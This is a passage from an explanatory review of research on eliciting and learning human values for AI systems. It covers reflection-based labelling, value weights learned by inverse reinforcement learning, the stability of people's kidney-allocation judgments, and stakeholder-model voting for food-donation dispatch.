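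The nine-point lead doesn't prove that reflection improved anyone's thinking. In the dialogue, people told the language model which features they cared about, which is useful information whether or not they had reflected. Only one of the nine people in the car study went back to explain the examples again, yet the lead appeared there too. Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people communicate values even when their views stay fixed. The model may have done better simply because it had more text. To separate the effect of reflection from that of length, researchers could give the baseline an equally long explanation that people wrote without being prompted to reflect.

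### How far people differed over one word

In the first study's conversations, the researchers identified twelve features that people used to judge respect. The most common was whether the agent stayed in its own orchard. Some participants excused a trespass if the neighbor had trespassed first, and others cared whether the agent entered an orchard while its owner was away. One participant used a single feature and three used seven. Only one pair of participants used the same set, and most people combined their features using rankings and conditions.

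The average overlap between two people's feature sets was 0.357, where 1 means the sets are identical. Two people who each use two features and share one of them would score 0.33. Agreement on the labels was also modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.336, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People agreed more on the car dilemmas, with scores of 0.464 for features and 0.460 for labels.

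Agreement was more likely low because participants meant different things by "respect" than because they labeled carelessly, even though they were all at one university and their average age was 24. Carelessness could lower agreement, since the same person doesn't always give the same answer twice. But pooling should average out random mistakes, so carelessness wouldn't explain why the pooled network, which had 630 labels, did no better than chance while the personal networks did somewhat better with 30 each.

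Their meanings also changed during the study. In interviews, several participants described starting with a simple idea, such as keeping to one's own orchard, and widening it after they saw clips that didn't fit. Some attributed the change to the system's suggestions. Blair and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it may be one, since a person who hadn't thought about garbage may well be glad of the reminder. But if the language model suggests garbage as a factor to everyone, many people will include it in their definitions of respect. The studies can't show whether the system helped people discover values they already held or gave them new ones. A researcher could check by giving similar users different suggestions and comparing their final definitions.

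### Learning the meaning of each value, then its weight

IRDA's reward model produces a verdict on each clip but does not separately measure how much each value counted. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that first learns a score, called the grounding, for how well an action serves each value. The method then learns how much weight a particular person gives to each value.

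Their running example is a driver choosing between two routes. The route through the city is quicker but burns more fuel. It scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, while the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the driver gives efficiency weight 2 and sustainability weight 1, the totals are

$$\text{city: } 2(-1.8) + (-2.0) = -5.6 \qquad \text{highway: } 2(-2.1) + (-1.2) = -5.4$$

She takes the highway, even though it is slower and she gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. The city route is 0.3 better on efficiency but 0.8 worse on sustainability, so she would choose it only if she weighted efficiency more than about 2.7 times as heavily as sustainability. The weights also depend on the units, so the same driver would need a different weight for efficiency if the designers measured time in minutes instead of hours.

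Because the weights trade an amount of one value against an amount of another, the first stage has to learn which option is better and by how much. For each value, experts therefore compare options using a number between 0 and 1, which comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. Against the highway, the city route would get 0.57 on efficiency, a slight advantage, and 0.31 on sustainability, a clearer disadvantage. Such numbers aren't easy to produce, so the researchers suggest letting people rate each option on a scale and having a program convert the ratings. A neural network then learns to score options on each value in a way that reproduces the comparisons.

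The second stage uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers from a person's behavior the reward that would explain it. The algorithm starts with a guess at the person's weights, computes how someone with those weights would act, and compares this with what the person does. It raises the weight on comfort if she collects more comfort than the simulated person does, and lowers the weight if she collects less. It repeats this until the simulated behavior matches hers.

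### Tests on simulated people

The researchers tested the method on simulated agents whose weights they had chosen, so they could check the results exactly. In one test, a firefighter balances professionalism (good and safe practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible, whatever the consequences). Evacuating people from an intense fire in an unfamiliar building scores high on proximity, but it may score low on professionalism because the firefighter could die. The method recovered the weights to within about 0.002, and the learned preferences matched the true ones on more than 99 percent of test comparisons.

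In the other test, simulated drivers who gave different weights to sustainability, comfort and efficiency crossed part of Shanghai's road network. Here the method sometimes got the weights wrong. One driver's true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the method estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Faster roads in this network also tend to use less fuel, so a driver who wants only speed behaves much like one who also wants to save fuel. The errors barely affected predictions. Even for this driver, the learned weights ranked pairs of routes correctly 95 percent of the time.

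Whether the wrong weights matter depends on how the system uses them. They would be good enough for suggesting routes on the same roads, but not for telling the driver what she cares about. They would also fail if faster roads no longer used less fuel. Suppose a new road is equally comfortable and saves 0.3 units of time but burns two more units of fuel. The driver's true weights favor it by 0.67 × 0.3, or 0.20. Under the learned weights, it gains 0.13 for time and loses 0.30 for fuel, so the system would steer her away from the road she wants.

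The simulations also made the task easier than it would be with a real driver. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues computed the weights from each agent's complete decision rule, but in practice they would have only a sample of trips. The first stage used 10,000 comparisons for each value in the firefighter test and 7,000 in the road test. They prove that if a value depends on a few features in a simple additive way, comparing one more route than there are features can be enough, for example four well-chosen routes for three features. But designers usually don't know whether a value has that form.

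The method also assumes that people mean roughly the same thing by each value and differ only in how much weight they give it. That is plausible for fuel use, but for respect it conflicts with Blair and colleagues' finding that participants disagreed about what counts as respectful before any weighing began. Designers could learn the meanings from one user alone, but that user would have to supply all the comparisons.

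### Why behavior alone doesn't settle what someone values

The driver's wrong weights are a mild case of a general problem. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give a simpler example, in which someone with three options always takes the first. Her choices show that she prefers it to the other two, but not how she ranks those two. Designers could easily find out by asking her. For the driver, they could look for choices between a fast road that uses more fuel and a slower one that uses less, which would separate the two weights.

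More choices can't solve the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Suppose the applicant always picks a gentle reply over a blunt one. A designer could explain this with a reward function *R* that gives the gentle reply 1 and the blunt reply 0, and assume that she perfectly maximizes *R*. But the designer could also reverse the sign, so that the gentle reply gets −1 and the blunt one 0, and assume that she perfectly minimizes the reward. The two theories predict the same choice here and in every other situation, because

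$$\arg\max_a R(a) = \arg\min_a \big(-R(a)\big)$$

A third theory fits equally well: she values neither reply and picks the gentle one out of habit. The assistant should be gentle if the first theory is right and blunt if the second is, while under the third it makes no difference.

Nobody believes the second theory, but nothing in the record of her choices rules it out. We reject it because we assume that people mostly try to get what they want, and inverse reinforcement learning builds in a similar assumption. In Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' version, agents choose according to their values except to break ties, and no agent wants less of any value. These assumptions rule out the second theory, but they are too strong for real people, who make mistakes. The system would learn those mistakes as part of what people want.

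A more modest approach is to assume that people make particular errors. If the designers believe that people overvalue praise just after a rejection, they can give less weight to choices the applicant makes on the evening she is rejected. This helps only if they are right about the error, and her choices alone can't confirm that.

Designers can also ask her, "Do you want to hear about the faults that could get you rejected again?" Asking only partly avoids the problem, because an answer is behavior too, and someone who perfectly minimized her own reward would answer misleadingly. Designers still have to assume that she understands the question and is trying to answer truthfully. This is much weaker than assuming that all her choices serve her aims, and people rely on it in almost every conversation. IRDA also relies on it, because it learns from people's explanations of their judgments.

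### What users want to do themselves

Explanations take time, and not everyone wants to provide them. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked twelve researchers who use language models in their work how they would like to influence a model while using it. The researchers came from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities. For two weeks before a three-hour workshop, they kept diaries of moments when a model's response didn't fit the situation. At the workshop, they discussed which values had been at stake, chose images to represent how they would like to deal with such moments, and sketched tools for doing so.

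Many diary entries described plain failures, such as invented authors, false quotations and broken links. One participant asked for help with code and got "bulletproof" fixes that didn't work. Other entries involved a narrow point of view. One participant asked broadly about movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another, who was designing a study, got a response from a model saying that excluding people in a mental health crisis would conflict with her approach to lived experience. A few participants reported no trouble.

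These problems need different fixes. No researcher wants fabricated references, so a developer can fix those without learning anybody's personal values. The slavery answer is a better case for personalization, since one historian may want American sources and another may not. The diaries used a deliberately broad definition of misalignment that included both problems, so the entries show what annoys people about language models more clearly than how often a model misjudges their values.

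Arzberger and colleagues grouped what participants wanted to do into four roles. A *calibrator* adjusts the model's behavior, for instance with a slider that trades one value against another. A *sensemaker* tries to understand the model's standpoint before deciding how much to rely on it. One participant sketched a world map showing which countries an answer draws on, with a compass for shifting the focus. A *community steward* works on shared habits, such as a common library of good prompts. A *boundary setter* decides when not to use the model at all.

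Designers can easily overlook the last role. One group, concerned with research on vulnerable people, deliberately chose to withdraw from the model in keeping with their values. In another group, one participant proposed a daily limit on use, and another wanted a guide that would ask users to consider whether the model was likely to help. A system that learns only from interactions would miss a preference for not using it, because people who stop using it provide no more data. Some participants didn't want the work. One had no interest in learning prompting techniques, and another spent longer instructing a model to make a figure than drawing it would have taken. Arzberger and colleagues conclude that taking part should be optional and that developers remain responsible for harmful defaults.

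The evidence about what users in general want is thin, because the twelve participants came through the researchers' own academic networks and sketched tools without using them. Many found it hard to name the value at stake when a response annoyed them, and harder still to turn that value into a working control. Their difficulty is informative because they were educated people with three hours and a facilitator, and the applicant would have neither the time nor the help.

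### Reward models for individual users

Developers can reduce the labeling each person must do by using data from other users. Blair and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Sriyash Poddar and colleagues that represents each user by hidden variables, a short list of numbers. The reward model then computes a score *r*(*x*, *y*, *z*) from the prompt *x*, the reply *y* and the user's numbers *z*. Users share most of the network, so the system doesn't need extensive labels from each person. If the applicant's first few choices resemble those of earlier users, the model can predict her later choices from theirs. Its predictions would be less reliable for someone with unusual values, who stands to gain most from a personal model.

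*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns one shared meaning for each value and groups people who give the values similar weights. More groups can fit individuals more closely, but the groups may then hardly differ from one another, so the researchers designed their quality measure to balance close fit against differences between groups. People report only which of two options they prefer, or that they are indifferent, whereas the earlier method needed finely graded comparisons. The method needs more data from each new user than methods that represent a user with a list of numbers, and the tests again took place in synthetic environments.

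Better prediction doesn't always justify a separate model for each person. Where people largely agree, as they did about the car dilemmas, pooling their answers worked about as well as separate small networks, and clearly better for pictures. Personal models are most useful for values people disagree about, such as respect. Even then, the result may affect other people, as it does the applicant's future patients.

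A personal model may also learn to flatter, with no comparisons from other readers to correct this. The applicant's values may change while the model still uses the old data. Updating it requires collecting more information, which may be quite intimate, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that such data may need privacy guarantees.

She could catch some of these errors if she could inspect what the system has learned. IRDA keeps a conversation that she can read and correct. A set of weights is quicker to check, though the weights learned for the simulated driver predicted her choices well and still included a concern for fuel that she didn't have. She couldn't interpret a list of hidden numbers, so she would have to judge the model by its replies.

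## Kidney allocation: whether people give the same answer twice

The nursing applicant might pick a gentle reply tonight and a blunt one on Thursday, even if her essay and prospects haven't changed. A developer who asks her only once can't detect this. Researchers have studied this problem closely with a graver choice, by asking people which of two patients should get a kidney.

Kidney allocation suits the purpose because there are too few kidneys for the patients who need them, and medical facts alone don't settle how to rank those patients. Researchers can describe a patient with a handful of numbers, which makes it easy to generate thousands of comparisons. Computers already help allocate kidneys, too. In a *kidney exchange*, two patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors. Finding the best set of trades in a large pool is too hard to do by hand, so exchanges in the United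 States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms, and committees often choose the weights that give some patients priority.

### From a public survey to a tie-breaking rule

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tested whether members of the public could supply those weights. They first asked 100 people to name four patient attributes that a policy should consider and four that it should not. Age was the most common answer for what should count, listed 80 times, compared with 10 times for what should not, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Controllable health habits came next, then general health. The researchers kept these three and dropped less popular suggestions such as dependents.

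The study reduced each attribute to two values: 30 or 70 years old, one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gives eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people judged all 28 pairs. The 30-year-old light drinker with no other major health problem won 94 percent of comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission won 6 percent.

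Freedman and colleagues turned the choices into weights by fitting a Bradley–Terry score to each patient type and raising e to that score. The top type has a weight of 1 and the same patient with cancer has 0.236, so the model predicts that 81 percent of people (1/1.236) would choose the one without cancer. People will choose her whether they think her claim is slightly better or far stronger, so the weights don't show that saving her is four times as important.

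The researchers therefore used the weights only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of transplants the pool allows, then chooses the arrangement with the highest total weight among those that reach this number. It never reduces the number of transplants to favor a preferred type of patient. For example, if one patient could trade donors with either of two others, both trades would produce two transplants, so the algorithm would use the weights to choose between them.

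In simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62 percent of patients found a match whether or not the weights were used. With the weights, the highest-ranked type of patient matched nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked, and almost all of the difference was among patients and donors with hard-to-match blood types. Replacing the weights with nearly equal numbers in the same order barely changed the results, so the ranking mattered much more than the exact weights.

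Freedman and colleagues call this a proof of concept and say that a real exchange would need to involve patients, donors and surgeons. They also concede that people's moral judgments are inconsistent. Each participant saw each pair only once, so the survey couldn't measure how inconsistent those judgments are.

### Asking the same questions for two weeks

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people give the same answer twice. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for a second. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and each person could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Study One described the patients by decades of life gained, child dependents, past drinking and serious crimes. Study Two used years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity.

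Most pairs were random, but the same six appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice per session in Study Two. The researchers expected participants to agree almost unanimously on three of the six and to disagree on the other three. They reordered the features and swapped the patients' left and right positions to make the pairs harder to recognize. Many people dropped out, and the results cover only the 19 people in Study One and the 52 in Study Two who answered at least half of the questions.

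*Response stability* is the percentage of the time that a person gave her more common answer to a repeated question. Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten has a stability of 80 percent. The minimum is 50 percent, but a person who tossed a coin each time would average about 59 percent over twenty repetitions, because chance usually puts one answer ahead.

In Study Two, stability was about 99 percent on the three uncontroversial pairs and 86, 86 and 88 percent on the controversial ones. In Study One, only one pair divided people as much as the researchers had intended, and its stability was 90 percent. Boerstler and colleagues report that people departed from their usual answers on controversial pairs about 10 to 18 percent of the time, but their figures for these four pairs range from 10 to 14 percent. Individual scores on controversial pairs ranged from 50 to 100 percent, and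 only five of the 52 people in Study Two were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

One of the controversial pairs shows why the choice was hard. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, has an elderly dependent, has waited five years, could work 20 hours a week and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents, has waited three years, could work 40 hours and is obese. Participants chose A 53 percent of the time.

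People don't seem to waver because they rush. On this pair, they took longer on average when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds) than when they gave it (9.1 seconds), and the other two controversial pairs showed the same pattern. Study Two also asked people to confirm every choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2 percent of the time, so few of the departures can be slips that people noticed. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, since the patients in one uncontroversial pair differed on all five features and stability was still 99 percent.

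Instability was most closely linked to difficulty. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, added up a score for each patient, and treated a small gap between the two scores as a sign of a hard choice. On controversial pairs, stability rose with the gap (correlation 0.43). This result is partly circular because the weights were estimated partly from answers to the repeated pairs, so someone who wavers between two patients will tend to get similar scores for them.

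The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session's answers and compared the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, two models of the same person agreed 80 percent of the time on average, while models of different people agreed 73 percent of the time. Models of a simulated person who always followed one fixed rule agreed only 89 percent of the time, because 60 answers aren't enough to identify the rule exactly.

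Boerstler and colleagues take the nine-point shortfall as evidence that people changed how they made decisions between sessions. But their simulated person never gave an unusual answer. A real person who sometimes did would also produce different models on different days, even with constant priorities, so a fairer simulation would have included some unusual answers. The gap between 80 and 73 percent is also misleadingly small, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used only one session each and so contained more error. With equal amounts of data, people would probably look more distinct from one another.

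### The limit on accuracy

Suppose someone gives her usual answer to a question 86 percent of the time. A system that always predicts that answer will be right 86 percent of the time, and no other fixed prediction can do better, even if the developers know everything about her values. A model that scores 80 percent on such questions is therefore only six percentage points below the best score a fixed prediction can get.

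Two of her answers will agree even less often. If they are independent, the chance that both are her usual answer or both are the other one is

$$0.86^2 + 0.14^2 \approx 0.76$$

If a person gives their usual answer 86 percent of the time, a developer who checks one of their answers against another will find a mismatch about a quarter of the time, even without recording errors. The mismatch rate is lower in a group with the same average stability if some people are more consistent than others. For example, if half the group always give the same answer and the other half give their usual answer 72 percent of the time, two answers from the same person will differ about 20 percent of the time on average.

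Asking her several times helps to identify her usual answer, but it doesn't make her next answer any easier to predict. A single answer matches her usual one 86 percent of the time. If her answers are independent, the majority of three matches it 95 percent of the time, and the majority of five 98 percent.

When developers combine many people's answers, much of this randomness cancels out. If 60 percent of a large group usually favor patient A and everyone gives their unusual answer 14 percent of the time, about 57 percent of the recorded answers will still favor A, a smaller majority. The majority can reverse if one side wavers more than the other. For example, if 55 percent usually favor A but choose A only 80 percent of the time, while B's supporters always choose B, A gets 44 percent of the answers. In Freedman and colleagues' exchange, where the ranking matters most, wavering would do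 the most damage between types of patient that are already close.

### Changed views and noisy answers

These limits assume that the prediction stays the same, but a person may change her mind. Suppose two people each see the same pair ten times. One chooses A six times and then B four times. The other chooses each option as many times as the first person did, but switches back and forth. Both have a stability of 60 percent. A system that followed the latest answer would make one mistake with the first person, when she switched, but it would often be wrong about the second.

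In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these cases with a larger study. Of the 1,410 participants, they analyzed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, held about two days apart. Each session again had 60 pairs of patients, this time with eight features. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. In the easiest two, seven features favored one patient and one favored the other. In the hardest two, four features favored each patient.

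On average, people departed from their usual answers 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. Answers were again less stable for harder pairs. This time the researchers estimated difficulty only from the pairs that didn't repeat, which removes the circularity in the earlier result. People whose choices depended on more features also gave less stable answers.

The researchers proposed looking at response stability together with *model stability*, which measures how well models from different sessions agree beyond what chance would produce. If a person's answers vary but her models stay similar, her priorities probably haven't changed much and her answers are noisy. If her models change too, her priorities may have moved. They divided people at the median of each measure, which gave four groups:

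| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More similar | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| More stable | Less similar | 49 | Did the same, but started with more features |
| Less stable | More similar | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
| Less stable | Less similar | 153 | Kept using many features but changed their importance |

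This method can't reliably separate changes in people's priorities from noise. Erratic answers also make the fitted models vary, so the 153 people in the last group may have changed their priorities, answered inconsistently, or both. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that these people may simply have been more prone to random responses. Dividing people at the median also labels about half of them unstable, however consistent the whole group is.

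The growth in prediction errors is better evidence that people's views changed. If answers vary randomly around a fixed view, a model trained on Monday should be about as accurate the next week as on Wednesday. For the last group, errors rose as people answered more questions after the training session, and the rise was statistically significant for models trained on three of the four sessions tested. Tiredness could produce the same rise if people answered more carelessly later on. The researchers could check this by comparing answers to the two showings of each pair within a session. Tired people would contradict themselves more often within later sessions, whereas people who had changed their minds would tend to be consistent within a session but disagree with their answers from earlier ones.

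Even when a change is clear, a system may not be right to follow it. People in the first two groups came to rely more on a single feature, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered most, or perhaps because they were tired of reading all eight. Keswani and colleagues think a system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second. Giving recent answers more weight suits someone who has changed her mind, but for someone whose answers are noisy, it discounts older answers that would help average out the noise. The researchers conclude that developers can't tell from choices alone why an individual changed, so they also need to learn people's reasons.

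### How people explain their choices

Earlier interviews give some idea of those reasons. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked twenty Americans to imagine helping a hospital committee write its rules for allocating kidneys. Participants discussed which patient features should count, then chose one patient from each of three pairs. Two of the pairs came from Boerstler and colleagues' study, where many people had changed their answers.

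Ten of the twenty participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. A weighted sum gives every dependent the same weight, so going from one dependent to three counts twice as much as going from none to one. Other participants thought dependents were relevant only if they were young, which makes the weight on one feature depend on another.

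People also combined features in different ways. Some compared the patients on the feature they considered most important, and looked at the next one only if the difference was small. Others counted how many features favored each patient. Most said that assigning weights described their approach well, but they could compare the weights only roughly and couldn't give numbers.

Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. One first said that working hours shouldn't matter, then began using them as a sign of how well the patient would live after the transplant. Six expressed uncertainty, and some wanted more information about the patients. Missing information can change people's answers even when their values stay the same. If a participant pictures a patient's dependent as a toddler on Monday and a teenager on Wednesday, she may choose differently while applying the same principle.

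Twenty interviews can show that people reason in these ways, but they can't show how common each way is. People's explanations of their own choices can also be inaccurate. In the later study with repeated sessions, the participants with the most stable answers rated more features as important than their choices seemed to reflect.

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) builds some of these habits into a two-stage model. The model first learns how a person simplifies each feature, for example by ignoring it or treating the number of dependents as a yes-or-no question. It then combines the simplified features to predict her choice. The researchers report that it predicted kidney decisions at least as accurately as earlier models. Its accuracy is still limited by the person's consistency, but she could read its rules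 and reject any that misrepresent her.

### Whether there is a value to learn

The near-perfect stability of people's answers on easy pairs is some evidence that they have stable values about kidneys and that surveys record more than passing moods, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Almost anyone will choose a patient who is better off on nearly every feature that matters, so these answers reveal little about how a person trades one consideration against another. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, close decisions are the most informative about those trades, and they are also the least stable. A single survey is therefore much more reliable for showing that people value additional years of life than for showing how many years they would give up to help a patient with a dependent.

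People with stable values can also waver on close decisions. Someone who consistently thinks that two patients have equal claims has to pick one when the survey offers no third option, and she may pick differently each time even though her view hasn't changed. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares language models with people on such dilemmas, describes hesitation as pervasive even in carefully controlled experiments. Because the choice matters to the patients, a participant's arbitrary pick shouldn't decide it. Surveys could let people say they have no preference, and a kidney exchange could then break the tie by lottery.

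Other people waver because they haven't yet decided how to reconcile their values, like the person Dewey and Tufts thought needed to reflect. Repeating the question will show that they are uncertain, but it may not help them decide. They may need facts about the patients, or a conversation like the interviews in which four people changed their opinions. Until they decide, a system that reports the answer they give slightly more often as their value overstates how settled their view is.

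For most people, the evidence supports the milder conclusion that one survey is not enough when the choice is close and the stakes are high. Developers should repeat the close questions on different days and ask for reasons when the answers change. This is difficult because sessions in the larger study took about 22 minutes, and fewer than a third of the people who started gave valid answers in three of them.

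The participants were also members of the public judging imaginary patients, so it is unclear how far the figures apply to people with something at stake. Doctors or kidney patients might be more consistent, or might find the decisions harder. Records of real decisions can't easily settle this. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses national records of kidney offers to predict whether a kidney will be accepted within the first 100 places in the order of offers. Those decisions had real consequences, but the same decision doesn't recur under identical conditions, and accepting a kidney for one patient doesn't show who the doctor thinks should have received it.

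## Food donations: letting models of stakeholders vote

The kidney studies tested whether one person's answers are consistent enough to learn from. A system that serves many people also has to act when their answers conflict. One approach, called virtual democracy, is to build a model of each person and have the models vote on every decision. A charity can't call a meeting each time a grocery store has spare bread, but a computer can produce each model's ranking of the possible recipients in seconds.

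### An online crowd judges car crashes

Researchers first tried something close to this with people who had no connection to the system. On the Moral Machine website, visitors choose between two outcomes of a crash that a self-driving car can't avoid. The car might, for example, hit a wall and kill its three passengers, or swerve and kill a man and his dog crossing on a red light. The site's creators wanted to study how people judge such cases. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposed using the answers to make such decisions, and drew on 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people.

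Their method describes each outcome by features such as the number of victims and their age, sex, health and species. It learns a weight on each feature for each voter, and an outcome's score μ is the weighted sum of its features. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry, links scores to choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If someone would choose A 75 percent of the time, the gap is 0.67. The method then combines all the voters' models into one summary model. When a crash is unavoidable and the law doesn't settle what to do, the car picks the outcome with the highest score in that model.

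The system holds no vote at that point, because Noothigattu and colleagues proved that a vote would make no difference. Given such a summary model, the highest-scoring outcome wins or ties for first under any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats outcomes alike and never penalizes an outcome for moving up in someone's ranking. Most familiar rules meet these conditions. But the rules agree only because the summary has already averaged out the disagreements that would make their results differ. Suppose 60 percent of voters want to save passengers and 40 percent want to save pedestrians, all equally strongly. Averaging their weights gives a mild preference for passengers, so the car saves the passengers every time.

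The individual models also rest on very little data. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest asking each voter a few dozen questions, but the Moral Machine's visitors answered about 14 on average. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the data in which each voter's model has 24 weights, and 14 either-or answers can't determine that many. Even 60 answers left noticeable errors in the kidney studies. The summary averages over a million people, so it may still describe the crowd well, but it is much harder to claim that each visitor's model votes as she would.

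The most serious objection concerns who answered, and a larger sample doesn't address it. The respondents were whoever chose to play with the website. They didn't need to own such a car or live near one, they lost nothing by answering carelessly, and nobody could hold them to account for a death. Pedestrians in a city where the cars operate have a better claim to be asked, but the procedure gives them no more say than a visitor on another continent.

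### Modeling the people behind a food charity

Noothigattu and Ariel Procaccia, another designer of the voting system, then joined a project with people who did have a connection to the decisions. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit. Grocery stores and other donors call it when they have food that will soon expire. A dispatcher chooses a recipient, such as a pantry or shelter, and a volunteer delivers the food.

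Dispatchers could face more than 100 donations on a busy day, and they often chose recipients that were convenient or that they remembered from recent deliveries. As a result, 20 percent of the recipient organizations got 70 percent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to reduce the work and spread the food more fairly, but its staff weren't sure how to balance need against distance. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but because donors tend to be in wealthier areas, it also favors neighborhoods that need the food less.

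The researchers recruited all three staff members who oversaw matching, along with eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers and six donors, counting a couple who took part together as one volunteer. Everyone except the staff had replied to an email from the charity. All but one of the participants were white, which the researchers say reflects the city's volunteers and nonprofit staff.

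The people who eat the food have the most at stake, but they did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these people generally don't know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the pantries and shelters spoke for them. That is a reasonable stopgap for a first trial, but a pantry director may know which foods her clients need and still disagree with them about whether a small pantry far away should come first.

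Participants compared recipients on eight factors:

- travel time from the donor
- the number of clients the organization serves
- its neighborhood's access to fresh food
- the neighborhood's median income
- the neighborhood's poverty rate
- the number of weeks since its last donation
- the number of donations it received in the past three months
- whether the donation is a common type, such as bread, or an uncommon one, such as meat

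The researchers chose the factors with reliable data that stakeholders had mentioned most often in an earlier study, *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, 2017). They left out addresses and types of organization because these might hint at clients' race, sex or age and prompt biased answers.

Each participant first spent an hour choosing one recipient from each of 40 to 50 random pairs while thinking aloud, and the researchers fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model to the answers. In a second session, participants wrote their own scoring rule, giving points for each factor, and adjusted it after trying it on a few pairs. Writing the rule made some people notice contradictions. One volunteer had sometimes favored large organizations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't matter. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 questions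 so the researchers could retrain the participants' learned models.

In the third session, participants saw graphs of both models without being told which was which, and reviewed the cases where the models' answers differed from each other or from the participant's own. Ten of the fifteen people who reached this session chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. One of the five, from a recipient organization, kept his rule even though it predicted 76 percent of his answers and the learned model predicted 90 percent. He thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

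That 90 percent is one person's score. Across the fourteen people with results, the learned models predicted between 56 and 94 percent of each person's answers to 50 new pairs. The average was 83 percent, compared with 78 percent for the handwritten rules, and half of the learned models reached 90. Nobody answered the same pair twice as a test of consistency, so it isn't clear how much of the error came from the models and how much from people answering inconsistently. Lee and colleagues did notice low accuracy for participants who said they were applying their rules inconsistently.

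The two methods could also elicit different values from the same person. One staff member's learned model stressed travel time, because the pairs reminded her of daily operations, while her written rule favored poor neighborhoods. She chose the learned model because it reflected what mattered in practice, though she liked the written rule as a way to push herself. Both models recorded something she believed, so the choice between them can't be decided by accuracy. The test also favored the learned model because it used the same kind of question the model had been trained on.

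Eight of the 23 participants left before writing a rule or choosing between models. Their first-session models still voted in the final algorithm, even though these participants had never reviewed them.

### How the models rank recipients

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the algorithm combines the rankings with a *Borda count*. If there are *m* recipients, each ranking gives *m* − 1 points to the first, *m* − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last.

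Suppose three stakeholders rank pantries A, B, C in that order, and two rank them B, C, A. The scores are

$$A: 3(2) + 2(0) = 6 \qquad B: 3(1) + 2(2) = 7 \qquad C: 3(0) + 2(1) = 2$$

B wins 7 to 6, although most of the stakeholders put A first. B gains points because nobody ranked it last. This way of counting gives a minority some influence that it would not have in a simple majority vote. For a decision like this one, a broadly acceptable recipient may well be better than a divisive one.

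The result can also depend on an option that has no chance of winning. If pantry C closes for the day, the same five people prefer A to B by 3 to 2, so A wins. Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that ranked voting rules can't avoid this dependence without giving up another desirable property. Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count because it is simple and works well when the rankings are noisy estimates of what people want, as they are here. Developers who fit one chatbot reward model to many people's comparisons can unintentionally apply a Borda count.

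The algorithm shows the dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked recipients, with each one's score, its average rank in each stakeholder group and the features that made it stand out. The dispatcher then makes the final decision. Almost all the participants wanted a person to do this. One staff member pointed out that no computer would know which recipient loves peaches and bakes pies with them.

### How much each group's vote counts

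Five participants discussed at a workshop whether everyone's model should count equally, and the researchers put the same question to others in later interviews. All but one thought that influence should depend on a group's role. The researchers averaged the participants' proposals and divided 100 votes accordingly:

| Group | Votes for the group | People | Votes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | 3 | 15.3 |
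| Recipient organizations | 24 | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19 | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11 | 6 | 1.8 |

Thirteen of fifteen participants gave the staff the most influence, because the staff run the operation and know all of it. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave donors the least, because donors have no further part once the food leaves the building. The donors' willingness to rank their own group last counts in favor of this method.

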